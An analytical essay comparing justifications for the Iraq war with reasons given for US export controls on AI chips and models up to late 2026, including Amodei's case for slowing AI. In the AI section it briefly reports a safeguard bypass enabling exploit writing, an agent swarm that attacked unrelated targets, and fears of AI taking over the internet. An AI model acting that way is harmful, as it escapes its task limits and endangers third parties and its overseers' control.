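Before the invasion, President George W. Bush and Tony Blair argued mainly that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had defied UN resolutions requiring it to account for them, and had links to terrorists. American officials also hoped that a democratic Iraq would transform the Middle East. Both leaders spoke of Saddam's cruelty, but Blair told Parliament in February 2003 that Saddam could still save his regime by complying with the UN's demands. On the night the war began, Bush listed disarming Iraq first and freeing its people second.

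Investigators found no stockpiles of weapons and no significant pre-war link to international terrorism. As these reasons for the war weakened, both governments talked more about liberation. Roth (2004), then head of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, noted in *Humanitarian Intervention and the Iraq War* that the governments had mentioned this argument only occasionally before the war. In January 2005, Bush said in his second inaugural address that his country's ultimate goal was to end tyranny everywhere.

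Pattison puts the number of deaths from the war in the hundreds of thousands. Iraq Body Count, a project that compiles reports of individual killings, has documented roughly 200,000 civilian deaths from violence since the invasion, and about 300,000 deaths when combatants are included. Insurgents, sectarian militias and the Islamic State group killed many of these people, and foreign troops killed others. The count excludes people who died because the war had wrecked hospitals or water supplies.

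### Was ending tyranny an aim of the war?

The legal scholar Fernando Tesón defended the war as a humanitarian intervention without relying on weapons or terrorism. At a public debate with Roth, published as Carnegie Council's *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* (2005), he agreed with the critics that these were not good justifications. Tesón (2005), in *Ending Tyranny in Iraq*, argues as follows:

1. A government's stated reasons do not settle whether its action is justified. Someone who frees a hostage may say afterwards, mistakenly, that the kidnapper was threatening the rescuer's own life. The rescue is still justified.
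2. What matters is the agent's intention in Mill's sense. Any further goal is only a motive.
3. The United States and its allies intended to depose Saddam and end his tyranny, and they did so.
4. Their wish to remove a threat to themselves was a motive. It may lower our opinion of Bush and Blair, but it does not change what kind of act the war was.
5. The war therefore counts as a humanitarian intervention, and we can judge it by the principles for such interventions.

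These principles concern how bad the tyranny is, how much harm the war will do, whether the victims welcome it and, preferably, whether other democracies support it. Tesón treats them as considerations for or against a war, so a war that fails one is not automatically wrong.

The third step requires more than Saddam's removal. Tesón imagines that John frees Trevor from slavery in order to enslave Trevor himself. John has not rescued Trevor, though he would have if he had freed him only so that Trevor could repay a loan. Similarly, deposing a tyrant counts as liberation only if the intervener also helps to establish free institutions and does nothing to frustrate them. Tesón doubts that Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia meets this standard, because Vietnam imposed a harsh dictatorship. In Iraq, the occupiers organised an election in January 2005 in which eight million people voted. Tesón argues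 that if they had wanted only to punish Saddam, they could have left after removing him, saving soldiers' lives and billions of dollars.

Roth asked the Carnegie Council's audience to imagine that Iraqi generals had overthrown Saddam just before the invasion, and had promised to be just as repressive but to let weapons inspectors go wherever they liked. Roth was sure that there would have been no invasion, and Blair's statement to Parliament supports him. The example is good evidence that Iraqis' suffering alone would not have moved the American and British governments to fight. But Tesón can reply that it concerns their motive rather than their intention. A man who pulls his debtor out of a river so that he will be repaid still intends to rescue him, even if he would have walked past had someone else already paid the debt. To find out whether the invaders intended to liberate Iraq, we need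 to know what they planned to do after Saddam fell.

Roth also objected to the hostage example. In his version, a shopkeeper sees someone steal a candy bar and, knowing that the police won't come for that, reports an armed hostage-taker. A heavily armed squad arrives and arrests the thief. The arrest is a good result, but the false report caused a wild overreaction. Roth added that leaders have a duty to state their aims so that the public can debate a war beforehand. If Bush had asked Congress for a war to free the Iraqis, its members would have had more reason to ask who would police Baghdad.

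The two examples differ in whether force was warranted, as well as in whether the explanation was honest. A hostage needs a forcible rescue whatever the rescuer says about it, but the theft of a candy bar never justified sending an armed squad. Whether Iraq in 2003 was more like the hostage or the candy bar depends on what Saddam's government was doing at the time.

### Severe tyranny or mass killing?

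In *War in Iraq*, his longer essay for Human Rights Watch, Roth (2004) argues that only genocide or comparable mass slaughter that is under way or imminent can justify intervention without the government's consent. The organisation estimated that Saddam's party had murdered or "disappeared" about a quarter of a million Iraqis in 25 years, including some 100,000 Kurds in the 1988 Anfal campaign. Roth thinks that intervention would have been justified in 1988. By March 2003 the killing had slowed, and nobody seriously claimed that Saddam was preparing another massacre. Torture and summary executions continued, but Roth would have responded with diplomatic and economic pressure and criminal charges.

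Tesón gives much higher figures, including about 300,000 Shia killed after the 1991 Gulf War, which is more than Human Rights Watch's estimate for the whole period. Human Rights Watch had exhumed graves and gone through captured police files, so its estimate deserves more trust. Everyone in this dispute accepted that Saddam was a mass murderer, but they disagreed about whether his past crimes and continuing repression were enough to justify a war in 2003.

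The political theorist Terry Nardin sided with Roth on this point in a reply to Tesón. He argued that humanitarian intervention is a response to specific crimes that are happening or about to happen, not a way to remove governments because they are tyrannical. Intervening before a massacre can be justified if there is evidence that one is imminent, as there was when the UN commander in Rwanda asked for reinforcements in April 1994. Otherwise the threshold should be high, out of respect for other countries' autonomy and because even a just war causes injustice.

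In the notes to his rejoinder, *Of Tyrants and Empires*, Tesón (2005) denies that he would permit wars against ordinary oppression. His standard is severe tyranny, which lies somewhere between ordinary oppression and genocide. He also points out that crimes against humanity can include widespread torture and forced disappearances, so a rule that allows intervention against such crimes is looser than one that requires a massacre. This is a fair reply to Nardin, since Iraq's government was still torturing people in 2003. Nardin has to say which crimes are grave enough, and an appeal to tradition doesn't settle that. Roth draws the line at mass killing because war itself kills people, so he will not support one merely to free prisoners or even to stop torture.

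Tesón thinks Roth's rule rewards efficient murderers, because a government that finished a genocide quickly would be safe from intervention once nobody was left to save. Roth answered in their debate that a government that speeds up its killing also makes an invasion easier to justify while the killing lasts. That answer works only if someone is ready to invade within weeks. But Tesón's objection supports punishing murderers more than it supports rescuing people, and Roth wanted prosecutions too. Tesón has a stronger case when the argument rests on the living victims of the regime's continuing oppression.

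He relies for that case on the Kosovo commission, which cited the Albanians' release from long oppression when it called NATO's war legitimate. The precedent is weak because Serbian forces were also killing and expelling Albanians at the time, so the commission did not have to decide whether long oppression alone would have been enough.

People could accept that there were humanitarian grounds and still condemn how Bush went to war. Cole (2004), in *Humanitarian Grounds for Iraq War?*, accuses the Bush administration of hyping unfounded intelligence and undermining international law, but rejects Roth's claim that humanitarian grounds were absent.

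### Spreading democracy to make America safer

Tesón distinguishes two humanitarian rationales for the war. The "narrow" one is the intention to overthrow Saddam and free the Iraqis. The "grand" one is a strategy he attributes to the United States after the attacks of September 2001. The United States would make itself safer by promoting liberal reform in the Middle East and eventually everywhere, mostly peacefully but sometimes by force. He classes the grand rationale as a motive because Iraq would have been liberated even if the United States had become no safer and no other country had become a democracy.

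He calls this strategy "disquieting" because of its boldness, and concedes that it might fail. In his working paper of May 2005, he saw some signs that the insurgency in Iraq was winding down. By the time the journal published *Ending Tyranny in Iraq* that summer, he had changed this to "conflicting signs". Within a year Iraq was in a sectarian civil war.

Nardin objects that the grand rationale shifts attention from the people in danger to the intervener's security. If the United States fought mainly for its own sake and helped Iraqis only incidentally, he sees even less reason to call the war humanitarian. Tesón can use his distinction to reply that the search for security was only a motive. But the narrow rationale depends on the grand one more than Tesón admits. The United States could have removed Saddam and handed Iraq to a friendly general. One reason to expect it to hold free elections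 instead was its belief that democracy in Iraq would make Americans safer. That belief gave the United States reason to support the Iraqis' freedom only as long as they seemed likely to elect a government that Washington could tolerate.

Nardin's second objection is that the grand rationale puts the United States in charge of the international order, deciding which governments are legitimate and using its own forces to remove the others. Nardin thinks this belongs in a debate about empire. He notes that Tesón traces America's liberating impulse back only to Woodrow Wilson, which leaves out its earlier "liberation" of Cuba. Tesón replies that he never claimed idealism was the only American tradition. He also accepted Nardin's label, telling the Carnegie Council audience "I am a humanitarian imperialist" if that means wanting the only superpower to use its might for democracy and freedom.

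He argued there that one superpower with a good influence is better than a world of rival dictatorships. Those were not the only choices in 2003, when the world had dozens of democracies. Tesón prefers interventions to have the support of democratic states. France and Germany opposed this one, and he concluded that their opposition counted against the war but did not invalidate it. That may be consistent with his flexible principles, but it means his preference for democratic support did nothing to restrain the United States in the case he was defending. Nardin thinks states need agreed procedures because they disagree about what morality requires, so a procedure is of little use if a powerful state follows it only when it likes the result. His objection would apply even if the United States had acted purely from benevolence.

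### Troops, police and courts

Roth asks whether an intervention's dominant purpose is humanitarian. He does not require pure motives, and he told Tesón that he was not looking at the "narrow concept of intent". He thinks the dominant purpose matters because leaders make many decisions during a war that affect whether civilians live or die, and they will protect civilians better if doing so is their main concern. This is a primary purpose test, but Roth defends it with the same reasoning as the evidence view.

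His best-known example is the number of troops. General Eric Shinseki, the US army's chief of staff, had said before the war that the occupation would need several hundred thousand, but the Pentagon's civilian leaders dismissed his estimate and sent about 150,000. Disorder was foreseeable, since Iraqis had carried out many summary executions during the 1991 uprisings. Looters soon emptied government buildings and arms depots. The invaders had brought few troops with police training, so nervous soldiers shot civilians by mistake. Paul Bremer, the American administrator, then dissolved the Iraqi army, although Roth thought most of its ordinary members could have helped keep order.

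These failures are weaker evidence of purpose than Roth suggests. If Bush's real aim was to keep dangerous weapons away from terrorists, he had an excellent reason to guard arms depots, but his forces failed to do that too. Roth offers other explanations for the small force, including faith in high-tech weapons, reluctance to wait until the summer heat, and wishful thinking. A government could have made these mistakes whether it cared only about disarmament or only about Iraqis.

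Roth's example of the courts is better evidence. He thought an international tribunal would give Saddam's officials a fairer trial than Iraq's own courts, which had no tradition of due process. The Bush administration had supported such tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia but refused one for Iraq. In Roth's view, it feared that a new tribunal would lend credibility to the International Criminal Court, which it detested. If he is right, the administration put an aim of its own ahead of a better outcome for Iraqis.

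Nardin also infers the war's purpose from how the coalition fought it. He cites the bombing, heavy firepower in populated areas, the failure to provide security after the invasion, and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison near Baghdad. In his view, troops fighting mainly for the Iraqis would have shown more regard for their lives and dignity. Tesón replies in *Of Tyrants and Empires* that the coalition took special care to spare civilians during the invasion and that the insurgency was mainly to blame for the later deaths.

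Human Rights Watch's findings partly support each of them. American forces took great care when they attacked fixed targets chosen in advance. But they launched 50 strikes at Iraqi leaders, often knowing only roughly where the leaders' satellite phones were, and these strikes killed civilians and missed every leader. The army fired cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, into populated places. Roth estimated that these had killed about 1,000 people. The invasion's mixed record doesn't clearly point to one purpose.

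Insurgents were responsible for the people they later murdered, but a government deciding whether to start a war should still take foreseeable killings by others into account. Tesón argued in the debate that breaking the rules of war does not make a just war unjust; otherwise, the Second World War would have been unjust. That may answer the complaint about Abu Ghraib, since the guards' crimes were not part of the case for invading. But it doesn't excuse the failure to prepare for disorder, which was a flaw in the original plan.

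### Iraq and Iran compared

The argument about Iraq returned in 2026, when the United States and Israel launched air strikes on Iran. Iran's government had brutally suppressed an uprising that began in late December 2025, and some American politicians presented the strikes as a chance for Iranians to free themselves. In an essay written during the strikes, Pattison calls Iraq the "quintessential unjust war" of the past three decades and judges the war against Iran to be worse.

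He thinks regime change can be humanitarian if it helps to end a humanitarian crisis and something better is likely to follow, but that such cases are rare. In Iran he saw no obvious successor with enough support, and no clear way to remove the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime.

Pattison finds that Iran scores worse than Iraq on all three of his indicators of intention. On stated reasons, the invaders of Iraq had a workable plan for their announced aim of removing Saddam, although they had no plausible plan for what came next. The humanitarian claims about Iran were inconsistent and largely an afterthought, and bombing alone was unlikely to bring down the government.

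On conduct, Pattison cites reports that a strike on an Iranian primary school killed 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, and that some attacks hit the same place again after aid workers arrived. People had also warned beforehand that Iran might close the Strait of Hormuz and cut off fertiliser supplies. He gives no comparable account of the invasion of Iraq. Roth's findings on cluster munitions and strikes on leaders suggest the difference in care for civilians between the two wars may be smaller than Pattison implies.

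As evidence from past behaviour, Pattison cites Israel's abuses in Lebanon, American support for abuses in the West Bank, and the Trump administration's destruction of humanitarian aid programmes. He doesn't examine the United States' record before the Iraq war, which was mixed. It had helped to protect the Kurds in 1991 and the Kosovars in 1999. But in the 1980s it had given Saddam intelligence while he was using chemical weapons against Iranian troops, and it continued to extend him credit after Anfal. Roth doesn't treat that complicity as a reason against intervention, since he would not deny rescue to victims of genocide because of the rescuer's past. But that past can still be evidence of what the rescuer is likely to care about.

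Pattison then separates whether a war is humanitarian from whether it is justified. Some critics regard the 2011 intervention in Libya as humanitarian but unjustified, while a war to defend another state against aggression can be justified without being a humanitarian intervention. Showing that Iran's attackers meant well would therefore not make the war against Iran easier to defend. Pattison thinks the wars against Iraq and Iran were illegal, were not last resorts, and damaged the rules restricting force.

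Pattison sees one more difference in the Iraq war's favour. Before the invasion, Secretary of State Colin Powell had warned that whoever breaks a country owns it, and the United States did stay and try to repair the damage, however badly. Pattison sees no such commitment to Iranians. This difference is partly about intention, since it concerns what the attackers planned to do next, but it also affects justification, because civilians' prospects after a war depend on whether anyone will help to restore order.

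### What would have condemned the war anyway?

If Bush had launched the same invasion solely to free Iraqis, it would have passed every version of the right intention test, and Roth would have had to withdraw his complaint about its dominant purpose. But Roth would still have objected that no mass killing was under way or imminent, that nobody had tried to indict Saddam, and that the Security Council had not approved the invasion. Nardin would still have objected that a single power had appointed itself to judge other governments.

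Suppose that Bush had cared only about weapons, but that in 2003 Saddam had been repeating the Anfal campaign. On the necessity view, the war could still have been unjust if stopping the massacre was no part of Bush's plan. On the irrelevance view, the Kurds' need for rescue would have given him a just cause, and the remaining questions would have been about force, harm and the chance of success. The two views differ sharply on this imagined war, but much less on the actual one if Roth is right that it lacked a just cause.

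Someone who accepts Tesón's lower threshold still has to ask whether the war's benefits justified its harms. Human Rights Watch's estimate, excluding the 100,000 deaths in Anfal and the 30,000 that Roth attributes to the repression of 1991, comes to about 120,000 killings over the other 23 years, or roughly 5,000 a year. The rate in 2003 was probably lower. Saddam might have begun another massacre later, and freedom from his police had a value that death tolls don't measure. But the war was likely to kill tens of thousands of people, and no one could count on it to prevent as many deaths soon.

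Tesón's answer depends partly on when one judges the war. His article treats success as part of a war's justification, even though nobody can know the result until afterwards. In October 2005 he told a Carnegie Council audience that the occupation had been botched but the invasion was justified when it happened. E-IR's *Debating Humanitarian Intervention*, a review of a 2017 book by Tesón and the philosopher Bas van der Vossen, reports that Tesón came to treat proportionality as the most important limit on intervention. In the book, van der Vossen argues that a war's justification depends on its likelihood of success, given the facts at the time of the attack.

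By that standard, the invaders are not to blame for disasters nobody could have foreseen, and a lucky result would not have excused them. Roth conceded that in March 2003 it was probably reasonable to expect Iraqis to be better off without Saddam. But the decision was to invade with 150,000 troops, after General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, had said that several hundred thousand would be needed to keep order. Knowing that Bush cared more about weapons than about Iraqis might have made an observer more doubtful about the occupation, but Shinseki's estimate was a good reason for doubt whatever Bush's motives were.

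## What reasons do governments and companies give for restricting foreign AI development?

George W. Bush and Tony Blair gave several reasons for invading Iraq and changed which ones they emphasized after the invasion. American officials have also changed their reasons for AI controls. Since 2022 they have cut off China's supply of advanced chips, reopened part of it and then closed other routes. Most of these measures are export controls, legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign buyers. The measures described here all concern trade, though a few writers have proposed using force against AI projects abroad.

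Chips are the main target because developers need many thousands of them to train a leading AI model. Only a few companies, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, can design the best chips or build the machines that make them.

### From the first chip controls to the Diffusion Rule

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. It revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS said in 2022 that China could use the chips to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. One official mentioned the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

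Three weeks before the controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the United States used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. This reason supports wider restrictions than the others do. A government worried only about surveillance could refuse to sell to the police, but one that wants the largest possible lead has to refuse ordinary companies too. BIS did restrict sales to ordinary companies, but that doesn't show that keeping the lead was its real reason, because American officials also argued that China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its army made it unsafe to sell to civilians.

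In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the bureau published *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have let about eighteen allies buy chips with few limits, capped sales to most other countries, and continued to bar sales to China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also covered the unpublished weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of very advanced AI systems.

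The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the restrictions aimed to keep "countries of concern" from training advanced AI on American chips, while letting them use chips for purposes such as telecommunications and banking. It warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people build weapons of mass destruction, launch cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. According to Defense One (2025), a senior official who briefed reporters talked instead about America's lead, putting its models six to eighteen months ahead of Chinese ones and saying that "every minute counts". A separate rule for chip factories, published in the Federal Register (2025) the same week, described semiconductors as central to China's "Technological and Military Ambitions".

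The chipmaker Nvidia called the Diffusion Rule "sweeping overreach". In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-tier status. Neither complaint was about China, which the older controls still covered.

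### Selling China some chips

In January 2026 the administration relaxed those older controls. Until then BIS had presumed that it would refuse any application to sell China a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers applications for the H200 and similar or weaker chips case by case, if the seller meets certain conditions:

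- The chips are already on sale in the United States, and selling them to China will not delay American customers' orders or take up factory capacity that those customers need.
- Total shipments of the chip to China and Macau, measured by processing power, come to no more than half of what American customers have received.
- No military or intelligence body will use the chips, and nobody will use them for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
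- The Chinese buyer screens anyone who will use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before they leave.

If Nvidia has shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it can apply to send up to half a million to China. The cap rises as American customers buy more.

BIS justified the change by citing the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. It set the conditions partly to ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The rule contains nothing about human rights or about AI systems escaping human control.

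The rule also doesn't require a payment to the US government, although President Trump had announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers and that 25% would go to the United States. The day after BIS filed the rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, with exemptions for many domestic uses. The chips are made in Taiwan, and because of the testing requirement they have to enter the United States on their way to China. BIS explained the requirement as a check on what companies were selling, but it also allows the government to tax the chips.

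A government that wanted only tariff revenue would have no reason to cap chip sales, so revenue can explain why a government restricts fewer chips, but not why it restricts any.

### Restricting access to models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department turned from chips to AI models. In a letter on 12 June, it ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered every country and even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that would let users have the models find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic could not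 block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The department gave two legal grounds: its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. Mayer Brown's lawyers found that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground a factual basis, but they found no precedent for using that ground to restrict people in every country. The rules on military intelligence name particular countries, such as China and Russia.

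On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, and approved its use by American organisations that run critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5. By the end of the month a Fable customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. This control limited foreign use of an American product more than foreign AI development, though the two overlap when developers use AI to help build their next model.

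### Remote access and five more countries

A Chinese company that can't buy an American chip may still be able to rent one. Since 2009, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had not treated selling computing power over the internet as an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. So Chinese developers could train models on American chips in, say, Malaysia without anyone shipping a chip to China.

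A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrowed this opening. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Sellers also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. The rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

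The official reason, according to BIS (2026), was to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS called AI "super intelligence" and cited national security. The purpose is plainer in the text of the rule, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The restrictions are meant to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that the five additional countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on.

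BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". According to *Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, reports had just emerged that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The Treasury secretary was among those who had pressed for action against the company. Different departments therefore seem to have wanted different things from the same controls, so an outsider should be careful about attributing one intention to "the United States".

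The government also uses controls as bargaining chips. In November 2025, it suspended a rule that applied restrictions on listed foreign companies to the firms they own, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended some limits on rare-earth exports. A week before announcing the rule on remote access, the government extended that suspension to January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

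### Which reasons are official?

American officials have given most of the reasons that critics suspect them of hiding, including the wish to stay ahead:

| Reason | Where officials have given it |
|---|---|
| Military security | Throughout, from the 2022 controls to the 2026 rules |
| Human rights | In 2022 and January 2025, but not in the January 2026 rule |
| People using AI for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | In the January 2025 fact sheet; hacking abilities also reportedly prompted the June 2026 letter |
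| AI systems escaping human control | Not a leading reason for any of these measures |
| Technological lead | In Sullivan's 2022 speech, the January 2025 briefing and the January 2026 rule |
| Revenue | In Trump's December 2025 announcement, but not in the rule that followed |

"Catastrophic AI risk" can refer either to people misusing AI or to people losing control of it. Officials have cited misuse to justify AI controls, and this reason fits well with military security because the people they worry about are mostly enemies. Loss of control fits less well, because an American system could escape its makers as easily as a Chinese one. The US government has begun to discuss AI accidents with China, and in September 2026 the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting them. These diplomatic efforts are separate from its case for export controls.

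The argument that chip controls reduce the risk of losing control of AI comes mainly from companies and researchers. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical article in The Cairo Review, traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can regulate AI by regulating computing power. It also argues that many American policymakers see the competition as zero-sum and expect the winner to be whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). A policymaker could support the same chip ban for either reason.

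### Amodei's case for slowing down and staying ahead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the most prominent attempt to combine safety with an American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly. His first reason is that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His second is a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

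He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Companies give outside evaluators continuing access, like that of employees, so that they can check whether the companies are keeping their safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of checking whether everyone complies.

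Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well, and that companies could gain this time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He also asks the American government not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for American legislation, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejected a complete halt because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He repeated that the United States should work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

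This was not a sudden change of mind. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, asked him how he could support the controls after warning about racing. He said that "the two things aren't really opposed", because he worried about the countries being equally matched. When rivals are level, each fears that any pause will put it behind, but a country with a comfortable lead can stop and check its work without falling behind.

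Other statements from Anthropic put less weight on slowing down. Tarun Chhabra, a company executive who had worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, told the Senate in December 2025 that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to "maintain and extend America's lead" (Chhabra, 2025). He called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor within American control that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Anthropic also argues, in a paper on what the world might look like in 2028, that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules governing AI. Someone could accept both arguments and still want American companies to develop AI as fast as they can.

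### Can the United States slow down alone?

Rhodium connects the two parts of Amodei's position. If full recursive self-improvement is powerful and dangerous enough to need speed limits, then on this argument the United States can safely hold back its own developers only if something slows China's at the same time. Full recursive self-improvement means models building their successors without human help, which Rhodium says is not yet possible but may be near.

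Suppose, for example, that American developers are twelve months ahead and decide to work at half speed. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they catch up in two years. The Americans make one year's progress in that time, so they gain a year for safety work but use up their lead. If chip controls slow the Chinese developers by a quarter, they need four years to catch up, and the Americans gain two years. The lead stays the same only if both sides slow down equally.

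So the United States could slow down somewhat without any controls, by letting its lead shrink. Rhodium's "only" makes sense for someone who, like Amodei, wants to gain the extra time and keep the lead. An agreement with China that each side could verify would achieve both without denying anyone chips, but Amodei doubts how far such an agreement is possible. The argument gives a safety reason for chip controls only if American developers actually slow down, because otherwise the controls extend the lead without giving anyone more time.

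In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh these factors.

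Amodei's answer to that last question is that the risk depends heavily on how carefully people build AI. His argument therefore requires American developers to be more careful than Chinese ones. Yet the incident that alarmed him happened at an American company, and he writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American developers have been ahead for years, and Amodei himself describes a commercial race to the bottom, so a lead may not make them more careful.

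### China's response

China's government has said since 2022, before anyone in Washington proposed slowing AI down, that the controls are an attempt to preserve American technological dominance. It responded to Amodei's essay in much the same way. The Communist Party-owned Global Times quoted the commerce ministry as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, observes that the ministry treated one executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy. The essay is weak evidence of the US government's aims, particularly because that government had restricted Amodei's own models three months earlier. The ministry could have made a better case by citing the January 2026 rule, in which BIS gave technological superiority as an official aim.

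The newspaper also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. He objected that Amodei wants to hold China back and widen the American lead while admitting that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian, who works at an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, noted that Chinese open-source models are among Anthropic's competitors. Liu Shaoshan, of an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as a technology that will decide national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

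Rivals can cooperate on one danger while competing over everything else, so Xiang's objection doesn't show that Amodei is inconsistent. During the Cold War, the United States signed arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union while it and its allies restricted the sale of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. But the objection does point to a practical difficulty. If the United States will keep the controls whatever China does, the controls give China no reason to agree to limits on its own AI. The United States could offer to relax them in return for such limits, but "holding the line" suggests that Amodei does not want to trade them away.

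### A market leader asking for limits

Some Americans also agree with Xiao's point about competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei probably believes what he writes and that his proposals could all be good ideas. But Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when he made them. In Karpf's view, the proposals all benefit the company, and Amodei's fear of AI "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

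Karpf mainly argues against the idea that the AI industry can regulate itself. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks that if AI companies or their investors paid the evaluators, the evaluators would depend on them. If others paid the evaluators much less, he thinks many would end up applying for jobs at the companies. He compares the arrangement to that of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron.

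This is a weaker objection to chip controls, because the government sets those and can punish companies that break them. The worry about chip controls is that Anthropic is asking the government to hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Amodei has denied any such purpose. According to Washington Technology's *Anthropic CEO sees 3 areas where policymakers can help with AI* (2025), the company gave up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by refusing to serve Chinese companies and their subsidiaries. He said that wanting the same policy for chips was "not some attempt to manipulate and order the chip market".

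That sacrifice is some evidence that he is sincere, since a company interested only in the next quarter's sales would have kept the customers. But a company can also give up one market to protect its position in a much larger one. The speed limits he proposes are also ambiguous evidence of his sincerity. They would restrict Anthropic too, but slowing everyone down hurts the leading company less than those trying to overtake it. None of this shows whether the proposals would make AI safer, and Karpf doesn't claim that it does.

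### Do controls speed up China's self-reliance?

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others in the technology industry object that the controls will defeat their own purpose. According to Rhodium, they argue that recursive self-improvement is just another step in the normal development of AI, and that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner instead of remaining dependent on American ones. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, as Amodei does in having weaker competitors.

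In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra replies by asking where China would be now if it had been able to add American chips to its talent and energy. He thinks the race would be much tighter. This is a fair question about the past, but China may still be building an industry that will make later controls useless.

Rhodium estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030. In one scenario, Trump allows Chinese firms to rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the other, the United States enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and stops licensing H200s for China:

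| American policy | China's own chip production grows slowly | China's own chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Allows regulated access | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforces strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

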